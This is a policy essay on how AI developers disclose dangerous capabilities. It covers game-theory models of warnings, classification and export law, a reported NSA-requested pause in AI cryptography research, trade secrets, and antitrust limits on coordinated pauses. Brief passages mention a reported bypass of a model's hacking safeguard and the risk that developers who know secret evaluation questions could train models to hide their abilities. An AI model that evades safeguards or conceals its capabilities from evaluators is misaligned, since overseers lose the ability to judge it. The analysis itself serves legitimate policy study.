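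The sender could instead report privately to a smaller group of defenders without the rival finding out. A private report would lower the risk by 2 points instead of 3 and give the sender a return of 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced laboratory that warns publicly gains the extra 0.25 but loses 3 if the rival speeds up. It therefore prefers a public warning only if the rival speeds up after fewer than 0.25/3, or 8.33 percent, of public warnings.

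The rate at which the rival chases laboratories that warn in public settles at 8.33 percent. If it were higher, every advanced laboratory would report privately, and the rival would have no reason to chase the less advanced ones still warning in public. If it were lower, every advanced laboratory would go public, and the rival would chase more often.

About two-thirds of the advanced laboratories that report anything still report publicly. But laboratories now report 32 percent of dangerous findings instead of 21 percent, because they have less to fear. The overall chance of an accident falls by 0.1593 points, more than six times as much as with public warnings alone.

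Even so, defenders never hear about two-thirds of dangerous findings. With the same numbers, a law requiring laboratories to report every dangerous finding privately would lower the risk by 0.4 points. A law requiring them to publish every finding would raise it by 0.2 points, because the rival would speed up every time. Ding does not calculate these cases. Laboratories might respond to either law by testing less.

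### Why paying for warnings can backfire

A government that wants more warnings might reward them with money or protection from regulators. In Ding's example, a public warning has a return of 0.75 without any reward, and a subsidy adds to that.

| Subsidy | Dangerous findings reported | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 11% | −0.020 |
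| 1.725 | 13% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 21% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 4.2 | 26% | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 38% | 100% | +0.077 |

With a larger subsidy, more laboratories warn, including advanced ones that would otherwise stay silent. The rival responds by speeding up more often. Risk is lowest with a subsidy of 1.725, and above 4.2 the warnings do more harm than good.

Advanced laboratories issue 60 percent of warnings, whatever the subsidy, until the rival speeds up every time. An official who studied the published warnings would see the same accuracy and the same mix of laboratories as before, and could easily miss that the rival was speeding up more often. To notice, the official would also need records of the findings that laboratories withheld.

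A confidential channel that pays the same subsidy largely solves this problem. The public return exceeds the private return by 0.25 regardless of the subsidy's size, so the rival speeds up after at most 8.33 percent of public warnings.

Without a subsidy, warnings always lower the risk in this model. Sending a warning is a burden, so a sender that gains only protection from accidents will do it only if it expects better defenses to outweigh any harm from a faster rival. So it matters whether Altman was right about marketing. If Anthropic gained customers or prestige from its announcement, the gain worked like a subsidy, and the company's willingness to speak is weaker evidence that the warning made people safer. Anthropic also planned to charge Glasswing partners for the model once their credits ran out. Still, it gave up the revenue from a general release, and it had found real flaws. Carlini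 and colleagues wrote that outside experts who checked 198 of the model's reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases.

### Leaks, scores and other rivals

Ding assumes that private reports never leak, which is hard to believe after Anthropic's mistake with its unpublished files. A leak could be worse than a public warning, because only advanced laboratories use the private channel in Ding's model. A rival who heard about a private report would know that the sender was advanced, and would speed up.

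The same equations can include this case, though Ding doesn't work it out. If 20 percent of private reports leaked and laboratories expected this, the rival would speed up after about 28 percent of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk would drop from 0.159 to about 0.097 points. That is still about four times the reduction from public warnings alone. If more than about half of private reports leaked, no laboratory would use the channel.

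Anthropic's warning also contained capability scores. If every public warning in Ding's example had to include them, the rival would chase every advanced sender and no others. With a return of 4, advanced laboratories would report only 8 percent of their dangerous findings, and each of those warnings would raise the risk. Overall risk would still fall by about 0.048 points, twice as much as without scores, because other laboratories could warn without being chased. Scores therefore help when the sender has little lead to protect but do harm when it is ahead, as Anthropic seemed to be.

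The rival in this model speeds up only because it thinks it can still catch up, and in April 2026 catching up looked possible. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes Mythos Preview as a step up from earlier models in a field already improving rapidly. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that models anyone can download would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. Digital Watch cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind.

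Anthropic also had more than one rival. Ding considers a single competitor and finds that subsidies lead to both more warnings and more pursuit, even if the sender doesn't know the competitor's costs. With several competitors, one might give up because others are already chasing the same market, or might join in for fear of being left behind. Government officials who read the warning could also take it as a reason to move faster, since Anthropic wrote that the new capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to "maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

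### Who may hear a confidential report

A private channel works as Ding describes only if no competitor receives the information shared through it. Yet AI companies already have a private channel made up of competitors, the Frontier Model Forum. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional hearing that the nonprofit's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and "capabilities of concern", which include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Forum reported in its *Progress Update* that members had shared such information successfully.

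In Ding's terms, a report to the Forum about a dangerous capability is like a public warning that rivals hear but many defenders don't. With the numbers above and a subsidy of 3.25, a channel that included the rival and lowered the risk by 2 points per report would do slight harm overall. The rival would speed up after 57 percent of reports, which would add an average of about 2.3 points of risk per report.

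When the warning is about a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, competitors are among the defenders because the same prompt may work on their models. They also learn little from it about who is ahead. The Forum could keep sharing jailbreaks among its members and send news of dangerous capabilities elsewhere.

After interviewing 66 experts, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) that anyone who finds a dangerous AI capability should report it to a coordinator, preferably in the US government, who would pass serious reports to defenders. They adapted the idea from computer security, where researchers report a flaw privately and give people time to fix it before publishing. They estimated that an office of 15 people with about $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports.

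One of their imagined cases closely resembles Mythos. A company finds partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, and federal agencies work with the company to find and fix vulnerabilities. A year later, an adversary of the United States builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect. As in the weapons model, the rival of concern is foreign, and no domestic competitor speeds up in the meantime.

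AI companies are among the defenders who could receive reports under this plan, partly so that they can check their own models for the same danger. O'Brien and colleagues would leave model designs, training data and training techniques out of the reports, since thieves could use them to build competing systems. The reports would still include the computing power, training time and number of chips used. The coordinator could withhold some details, but any competitor who saw these figures would learn how large an effort had produced the capability. Contracts could forbid the government to pass reports to the sender's competitors, though this would conflict with treating those competitors as defenders. O'Brien and colleagues leave the legal problems of sharing with competitors to later research.

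*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving details of training only to governments. Other developers would still receive evidence of dangerous capabilities if they contributed reports of their own. This rule would exclude companies that contribute nothing, but a company that reports diligently could still receive the evidence while racing hard. Kolt and colleagues expect reporting to make developers more careful, because outsiders could check their claims about safety. They may be right about companies that underestimate the danger. In Ding's example, though, the rival already takes the added danger into account and speeds up anyway if the market is valuable enough.

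Warning defenders is hardest when a competitor owns the software that needs fixing. Mythos Preview found flaws in every major browser and operating system, and Google and Microsoft make some of the most widely used. If Anthropic had told neither company about the flaws, millions of people would have gone on using software it knew was flawed. It could have reported individual flaws without mentioning the model, but a company that suddenly received many expert reports from Anthropic could guess how it had found the flaws.

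A compartment inside the competitor might help. Google's security engineers, for example, could use the model without telling the company's AI researchers how well it performed. The need-to-know rule suits this case because an engineer can fix a browser without knowing how good the model is at mathematics. But the executives who decide whether to speed up would probably still find out.

Developers could also report new capabilities only to a body that builds no frontier models. In a brief on information sharing, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes developers voluntarily briefing a government agency about a new capability. The agency could then tell software makers what to fix without naming the source. A US agency might be a poor choice for someone worried about acceleration, since the national security agencies have orders to adopt AI faster. An independent body might be better, and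 Anthropic suggested that one could do this work in the medium term. Digital Watch questioned whether a single company should find flaws, coordinate their disclosure and control access to the model.

Any private list also leaves some defenders out, as OpenAI's objection to central decisions implies. A small hospital is unlikely to be among the 50 or so organizations with early access, though it benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows. The list's members can't keep a flaw secret for long, because attackers can study each fix once software makers release it. Carlini and colleagues' 135-day limit may allow enough time to repair a browser, but it would delay competitors by a few months at most. By October 2026, Anthropic was letting qualified security professionals apply for access to a newer version, Claude Mythos 5.1.

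## Government power to restrict research inside competing companies

In April 2026, Anthropic decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview. In June, the US Commerce Department used export law to decide who could use two newer Anthropic models. By the end of the year, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, had reportedly persuaded three competing AI companies to pause one kind of research, apparently just by asking. Classification would have been little help to either agency, because its rules barely cover what private companies discover on their own.

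### What officials may classify

Suppose an American company invents a much cheaper way to train AI models. Officials could easily meet some of the conditions for classifying it under the Obama White House's *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (2009), which still governs classification. They could describe the damage if China obtained the method, and the method would fit the category for scientific and technological matters. But the information must also be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control. The order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access. A method that a company developed with its own money normally fails this test, however dangerous it is.

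The result can be different when the government funds the research. Contractors, licensees and grant holders who produce information they think needs classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. If the Defense Department had paid for the cheaper training method, officials could classify it. If a rival then found the same method with private money, the order would not stop the rival from publishing it.

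The ban on classifying information to restrain competition depends on the official's purpose. Officials may classify a government-funded method because they fear China, even if American companies lose access to it, but not because they want those companies to slow down. An official worried about acceleration could argue that a reckless race at home also endangers national defense, but that argument is untested, and opponents would cite the ban.

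The order also bars officials from classifying information if they have significant doubt about the need, and from classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security. A better training method might improve medical software and cyberweapons equally, so people could argue for a long time about whether it is clearly related to national security. Outsiders would have trouble challenging a decision to classify it, because the rule about doubt creates no rights that a court can enforce, and the order's own procedure for challenges is open only to people with authorized access, which excludes a competitor who doesn't know the method exists.

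### Restricted Data and the *Progressive* case

Congress gave the government much more power over nuclear information. Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI “Born Secret”?* that even a student working alone can create Restricted Data, because such information is secret from the start. Anyone who passes it on can go to prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe it will be used to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law.

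The government used that last power in 1979. Howard Morland, a writer, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and written an article for the magazine *The Progressive* about how a hydrogen bomb works. Government lawyers accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that Morland had combined it in a way nobody had published before. Judge Robert Warren, with some apprehension, ordered the magazine not to print the article while the case continued.

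The order held for about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that described much the same ideas. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. The appeals court therefore never decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own work secret. The case also showed that an order against one publisher achieves little once a second person has worked out the same ideas.

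Zhang and Henderson think the doctrine probably applies to AI models that explain how to build nuclear weapons, even if a model pieces the explanation together from public sources. In their view, if a company publishes a model's weights and anyone can extract bomb designs from them, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data. If the company keeps the weights private and filters the model's answers, perhaps only a dangerous answer would be Restricted Data. They add that the Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine what its model produces.

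A developer's own warnings could count against it. Judge Warren gave little separate attention to the magazine's intent, and Zhang and Henderson infer that a company which had publicly warned about nuclear risks would struggle to claim it had no reason to expect harm. His ruling doesn't bind other courts, so this is an argument by analogy. If it is right, cautious developers have another reason to keep quiet about dangerous findings.

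None of this makes a training method secret. Restricted Data covers only nuclear information, so the company with the cheaper method could explain it to every competitor. Congress would have to create a similar category for AI. Such a law could cover independent discoveries at several companies, which the executive order can't do. But legislators would need to define the forbidden knowledge, which is harder for AI than for bombs because much of ordinary computing uses the same mathematics.

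The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 already lets the patent office order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if an agency thinks publication would harm national security, even if the government has no stake in the invention. A company can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent, and a company that hides its training methods has little reason to apply.

### Sorting people by nationality

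Export controls require a license to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. They also apply inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Under these rules, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee.

Like RAND's fifth security level, these rules can exclude a British safety researcher on a work visa in San Francisco while admitting any American at a rival company. They can miss American spies but roughly suit a government worried about espionage. They do little to slow AI development.

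The table applies each power to the company with the cheaper training method.

| Power | Could it cover the method? | Who could still have it? | Could the company keep using it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Only if the government owns it, controls it or paid for it | Cleared people with a need to know | Yes, with cleared staff |
| Restricted Data | No, unless Congress created an AI category | Cleared people with a need to know | Probably, unless Congress also required a license to use it |
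| Invention secrecy | Only if the company applied for a patent | The inventor, and anyone the government permits | Yes, if using it doesn't reveal it |
| Export controls | Yes, if the Commerce Department controlled it | Americans, and foreigners with a license | Yes, with American staff |

The gap in the last column is the problem for anyone worried about acceleration. Congress faced the same gap with nuclear energy, where the secrecy rules alone would have let any company with the right knowledge build a reactor. It filled the gap by separately requiring licenses for reactors and nuclear material.

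### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public relative of its restricted Mythos models with added safeguards against hacking. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. In the passage News Times (2026) quotes, he told Anthropic to get a license before sending Mythos or Fable models abroad or sharing them with a foreign person "wherever located".

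The letter covered allies and adversaries alike. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. Under the letter, a Canadian engineer who had helped build Fable 5 needed a license to keep using it, but an American engineer at a competitor did not. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

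Lutnick's stated reason for the restrictions was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials believed someone had found a way around the safeguard that kept Fable 5 from searching for software flaws. Mayer Brown cites press reports that an American company had alerted the government. Anthropic replied that the bypass had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before release. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking officials to lift the restrictions.

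The government's legal position was weak in places. An export expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used its power over emerging technologies in this way. Customers use these models over the internet without receiving a copy, and Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which this kind of remote access is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the existing law didn't. The provision on military intelligence also names particular countries, but the letter applied worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

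On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners that ran or defended critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5. The permission included their foreign employees and Anthropic's, so after two weeks officials had switched from restricting access by nationality to restricting it by employer. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that the company had agreed, among other conditions, to look for security risks and deal with them itself. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable.

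In this episode, the government held back one company and left its competitors free to keep working. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that nobody had explained why the government singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its next model to a small group. But neither step restricted training, and Anthropic's American staff could have spent those 19 days building a successor model.

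### Earlier attempts to control cryptography

The NSA has tried before to restrict knowledge that it didn't own. In the mid-1970s, university researchers began publishing strong new methods of encryption, a subject that governments had largely kept to themselves. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to an engineering society, warning that publishing such work could break arms export law. Meyer wrote as a private member, and the NSA denied being behind the letter. At a conference that October, the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman presented two students' papers because the university's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student.

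The next year the government used invention secrecy orders against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and a group of inventors in Seattle who had designed a phone scrambler. It withdrew both orders within months, after public protests. In 1981 a study group formed at the NSA's request recommended that researchers send the agency their papers before publishing. Some did, but submitting papers and following the agency's advice were both voluntary.

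By the 1990s officials were focusing more on products than on research. Export law treated strong encryption software as a weapon. After a free encryption program called PGP spread online, investigators spent three years examining whether its creator, Phil Zimmermann, had illegally exported it. They dropped the case in 1996, and the government relaxed most of the controls in 2000.

In 1993 the Clinton administration also proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted calls while letting government agencies hold the keys. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in the system and that the administration eventually abandoned it. Castro works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank.

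Castro's other example is why many cryptographers distrust the NSA. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the agency had secretly worked to weaken encryption, including by influencing a federal standard for generating keys. The standards institute later withdrew the affected algorithm. The NSA has to protect American communications and read foreign ones, so it can gain from a weakness that everyone else would want to repair.

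### Three companies stop at once

The new dispute began in private in the summer of 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

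Reuters gave more detail on 6 December, in a story Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two anonymous sources said all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic had been waiting since October, and both said Google's work had almost stopped in November. VandeHei was less certain that every company had complied.

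According to the same sources, the NSA was considering going further:

- People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking.

Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The legal basis isn't obvious either. Officials may classify cryptology, but the rule about ownership and control still applies, and a clearance normally gives access to information already classified. The NSA could get around this by hiring the companies to do the research, since they would then be producing it for the government.

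The companies have confirmed part of the story. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the findings did not affect the new federal standards for quantum-resistant encryption and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had told the government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks, but they did not mention a pause.

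The two companies also withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. The dates would not help anyone break a code, but they would show a competitor how long each company had been capable of such work. The statement still revealed that both had models strong enough to find the weaknesses.

### Why the companies could agree to this

If the reports are right, the NSA got several competitors to stop the same research at the same time, which the nuclear officials of the 1940s and 1950s never attempted with American companies or laboratories. Classification would only have kept the competitors from telling other people about the research.

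A government request also helps companies coordinate a pause, which they have trouble doing alone. A company that pauses by itself may fall behind, and an agreement among competitors might break antitrust law. The NSA could speak to all three companies and could in principle tell each one what the others had promised. That resembles the condition in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, where firms stop if they can see their rivals stopping. The companies would still have to trust the agency's word, and VandeHei was unsure who complied, which suggests that outsiders, at least, could not check.

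AI companies could agree to this pause more easily because the research concerned breaking encryption. They don't sell that ability, and they rely on working encryption themselves, so pausing cost them little revenue. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that encryption was "a little bit of special case" because of the government's strong interest, and that officials were right to decide who sees such work. Companies would find it harder to stop improving their main models, because that would threaten the products that pay for everything else.

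The NSA also had a stake in the proposed rules, because it breaks codes and would see the research first. The aim was to keep the knowledge from China while cleared people at home kept using it, as with weapons secrets. The companies' researchers were excluded for the time being, but the plan to give some of them clearances suggests that the NSA expected the work to continue.

This kind of secrecy also has a natural end, because knowing the flaws in the weaker encryption will be far less useful once banks, browsers and governments have replaced it, except for reading messages recorded earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing that encryption in their own systems in the first half of 2027. A delay of a few months therefore has some value even if foreign researchers eventually make the same discoveries. No repair can make a better AI training method harmless, so slowing the whole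 field would require secrecy to last much longer.

### The critics and the NSA's reply

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the plan would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The joint statement supports this worry, since two companies reached such findings independently. They may not have found the same weaknesses, but a third company with a similar model would have a good chance of finding some too.

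One of the Reuters sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese AI was only 90 days behind. If that gap also holds for cryptography, and Chinese researchers kept working, two months would use up about two-thirds of the American lead. But the general gap between models is a rough guide to the gap in one specialized field, and the NSA's own code-breakers presumably didn't stop.

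Castro objects that restricting research would weaken defense. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts by honest researchers leave more flaws for criminals and spies to find first. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both companies test what their models can do with cryptography before release.

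Their argument gets stronger if skill at breaking codes comes from general ability, as Mythos Preview's skill at hacking did. A company that keeps training stronger models would then also make them better at cryptography, whether or not anyone is studying the subject. The pause would stop the company from measuring that ability but wouldn't remove it.

Foreign researchers could lose the most. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and the proposed rules would require these companies to seek exemptions or keep key work for American staff. One source told Reuters that some cryptographers risked having the government classify their own research and then forbid them to read it. Such a ban would do to individual researchers what Congress did to British scientists in 1946, when it cut them off from work they had helped to do.

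The NSA answered on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The agency said it was protecting the companies from foreign spies targeting their technology and staff, so that they could develop that technology "at full speed with confidence".

It is unclear from this reply whether the pauses happened, because the quoted passages did not address cryptography research at the three companies and the agency didn't respond to further questions. Both accounts could be true if the NSA slowed one narrow field while helping the companies with everything else. Either way, the agency's stated goal is for American companies to build AI as fast as they securely can, so people who fear acceleration have little reason to expect it to use the same influence to slow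 AI in general.

### Rules that only some companies have read

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thought the cooperation over encryption looked smart.

Part of that system comes from a public order, the Trump White House's June 2026 *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It said that nothing in that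 section authorized a mandatory license for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to require Anthropic to get such a license.

Officials finished the framework by 1 August but didn't publish it. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that they showed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller developers and those that release their models openly. In September more than 25 organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to release it, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest companies.

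A company that has read the framework can plan a release around the government's review, while one that hasn't may learn only late in development that officials want to see its model. Developers who take part also help the government choose which trusted partners get early access, and that selection could include their own customers or exclude a competitor's.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to hide its abilities, and an attacker might learn which techniques worked. But the government could publish the procedure, the deadlines and the rules for choosing partners without revealing the questions. Currently, the companies most able to speed up AI have seen the rules, and those that haven't are mostly the ones with the least computing power.

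## Company secrecy: keeping a lead or slowing the field

AI companies keep their training methods from every competitor, American or foreign, without needing a government order. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner recalled that developers published almost everything until the early 2020s, which helps explain why so many companies had fairly good models. The leading laboratories then stopped publishing, and he expected the gaps between companies to widen.

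This secrecy shuts out the same people as a policy of denying knowledge to all competitors. It probably slows them a little, because each company has to rediscover what the others know. But a company hides a method in order to build better products with it, and those products give everyone else a reason to hurry. Amodei (2026) conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that although a leading company can do more to pull others towards safer practices, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

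### What a trade secret protects

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has actual or potential value because competitors don't know it. The owner doesn't have to register it, and protection lasts as long as the secret does. The owner can sue anyone who gets the information by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breaking a promise of confidentiality.

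Under the act, independent discovery and reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it) are not improper. If a rival finds the same cheaper training method on its own, it can use the method, sell it or publish it. The Supreme Court upheld state trade secret laws in 1974 partly because they left other inventors the same freedom.

Unlike secrecy, a patent requires its owner to explain the invention publicly, but it lets the owner forbid anyone else to use it for about 20 years, including people who discover it independently. Patenting a dangerous training method and refusing every license would be an unreliable way to stop its use. Publication would reveal the method in countries where the patent had no force, and the owner could rarely tell whether a rival had used it inside a data center.

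A company can also find a dangerous method, keep it secret and never use it. The act covers information that has only potential value, so the company could still sue an employee who took the method to a competitor. But the law doesn't require the method to stay unused. A new chief executive, or a buyer after a bankruptcy, could start using it immediately.

### When researchers change jobs

California, where many leading AI developers are based, has refused since 1872 to enforce most non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to work for a competitor after they leave. The main exceptions cover people who sell or leave a business they own. A researcher can therefore quit one AI company and immediately join its closest rival.

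A researcher who changes employers can't take files or pass on specific secrets, but general skill and experience belong to the employee. This boundary is hard to enforce because a person who has watched three approaches fail can steer a new employer towards a fourth without mentioning the first three. Knowledge of failures can be a trade secret, but a court would struggle to tell it apart from good judgment.

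An employer also can't easily stop an employee from moving to a competitor. California courts reject the argument that someone should be kept from a new job because they would inevitably use what they know. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also forbids orders that keep a person from a job merely because of what they know. When Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in 2025 for hiring away staff who allegedly took secrets, a judge dismissed the first version of the complaint because it described misconduct by the employees but not by OpenAI.

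Some companies tried to solve the problem by agreeing not to recruit from each other. The Justice Department sued Apple, Google, Intel and three others over such agreements in 2010, and in 2015 four of the companies paid $415 million to settle with their employees. A company can legally refuse to hire a rival's researchers only if it decides to on its own, without promising the rival.

Employees' freedom to move between companies speeds up the whole industry. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that it helped Silicon Valley outgrow Boston's technology companies, because know-how spread faster in California. People who worry that AI is advancing too quickly might therefore prefer non-compete clauses, which are easier to enforce in Britain than in California. But these clauses can also stop safety researchers from doing safety work for a year.

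### Theft for a foreign government and theft for a rival

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 set a longer maximum prison sentence for stealing trade secrets for a foreign government than for stealing them for a competitor. Section 1831 of the federal criminal code covers people who steal a trade secret intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or an organization or agent working for one, and carries up to 15 years. Section 1832 covers theft for anyone else's economic benefit, including an American competitor's, and carries up to 10 years.

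The harsher section covers theft for allied governments as well as hostile ones, so stealing a training method for a Canadian agency is the same crime as stealing it for a Chinese one. Theft for a private foreign company falls under the milder section unless the company is acting for its government. Someone who posted the method online out of principle, with no wish to enrich anyone, might not violate either section, although the owner could still sue.

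One Google engineer, Linwei Ding, faced charges under both sections. Aschenbrenner described how Ding copied text from Google's source files into a note-taking program, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google didn't notice at the time. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts under each section.

Foreign copying has also led American rivals to cooperate. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. The companies allegedly used the answers for distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. In April, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect this kind of copying.

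The three companies can share lists of suspicious accounts without helping each other build models, because the lists contain nothing about training methods. Through distillation, competitors can learn a lot from a product even when its maker keeps the method secret, and an American company could also learn from Claude's answers this way. Developers' terms of service usually forbid customers to build competing models like this, but the terms bind only people who accept them.

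### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

A company acting alone may lawfully hide a method, decline to use it or delay a model. Agreeing with a competitor to do these things is much riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits to competition against harms. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, which means they won't consider any justification.

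Competitors who agree to limit output usually fall into the second group. A joint pause is, in form, a promise by competitors to stop developing and releasing products, as Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explained. Felstead considered a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how firmly they commit themselves:

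- If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still halts another company's work.
- If the companies sign an agreement with each other, a court might call it illegal per se.

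To make a pause reliable, companies would want written terms, notice of failed tests, ways to check on each other and penalties for cheating. These features also make the pause legally dangerous, because they help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

Good intentions may not help, even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The court rejected this defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and action by state attorneys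 general, who don't have to follow federal policy.

There is good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to hold back a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The companies, which had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a public problem, settled without a trial. A joint promise by AI companies not to use some training method could protect the public, or it could save the companies the expense of competing.

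Congress has made antitrust exceptions mostly for companies that want to do more together, so five laboratories could use them much more easily to build a model together than to agree not to build one. A 1984 law, later extended to joint production, requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and limits damages against ventures that notify the government. It generally doesn't protect promises to restrict the members' other research. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they join government-sponsored agreements to expand supplies for national defense.

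A government request doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law either. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by arguing that federal officials had tacitly approved it. The companies that reportedly paused cryptography research at the NSA's request may be safe because no agency would want to sue them, but private plaintiffs can also bring antitrust cases. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, since companies that obey a binding law aren't conspiring. As of June 2026, there was no sign that Congress would pass one soon.

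### The lawsuit and the request for a waiver

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, but he did not call for a halt to training. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on safety research.

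Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination was legally difficult and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI responded favorably the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but said that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

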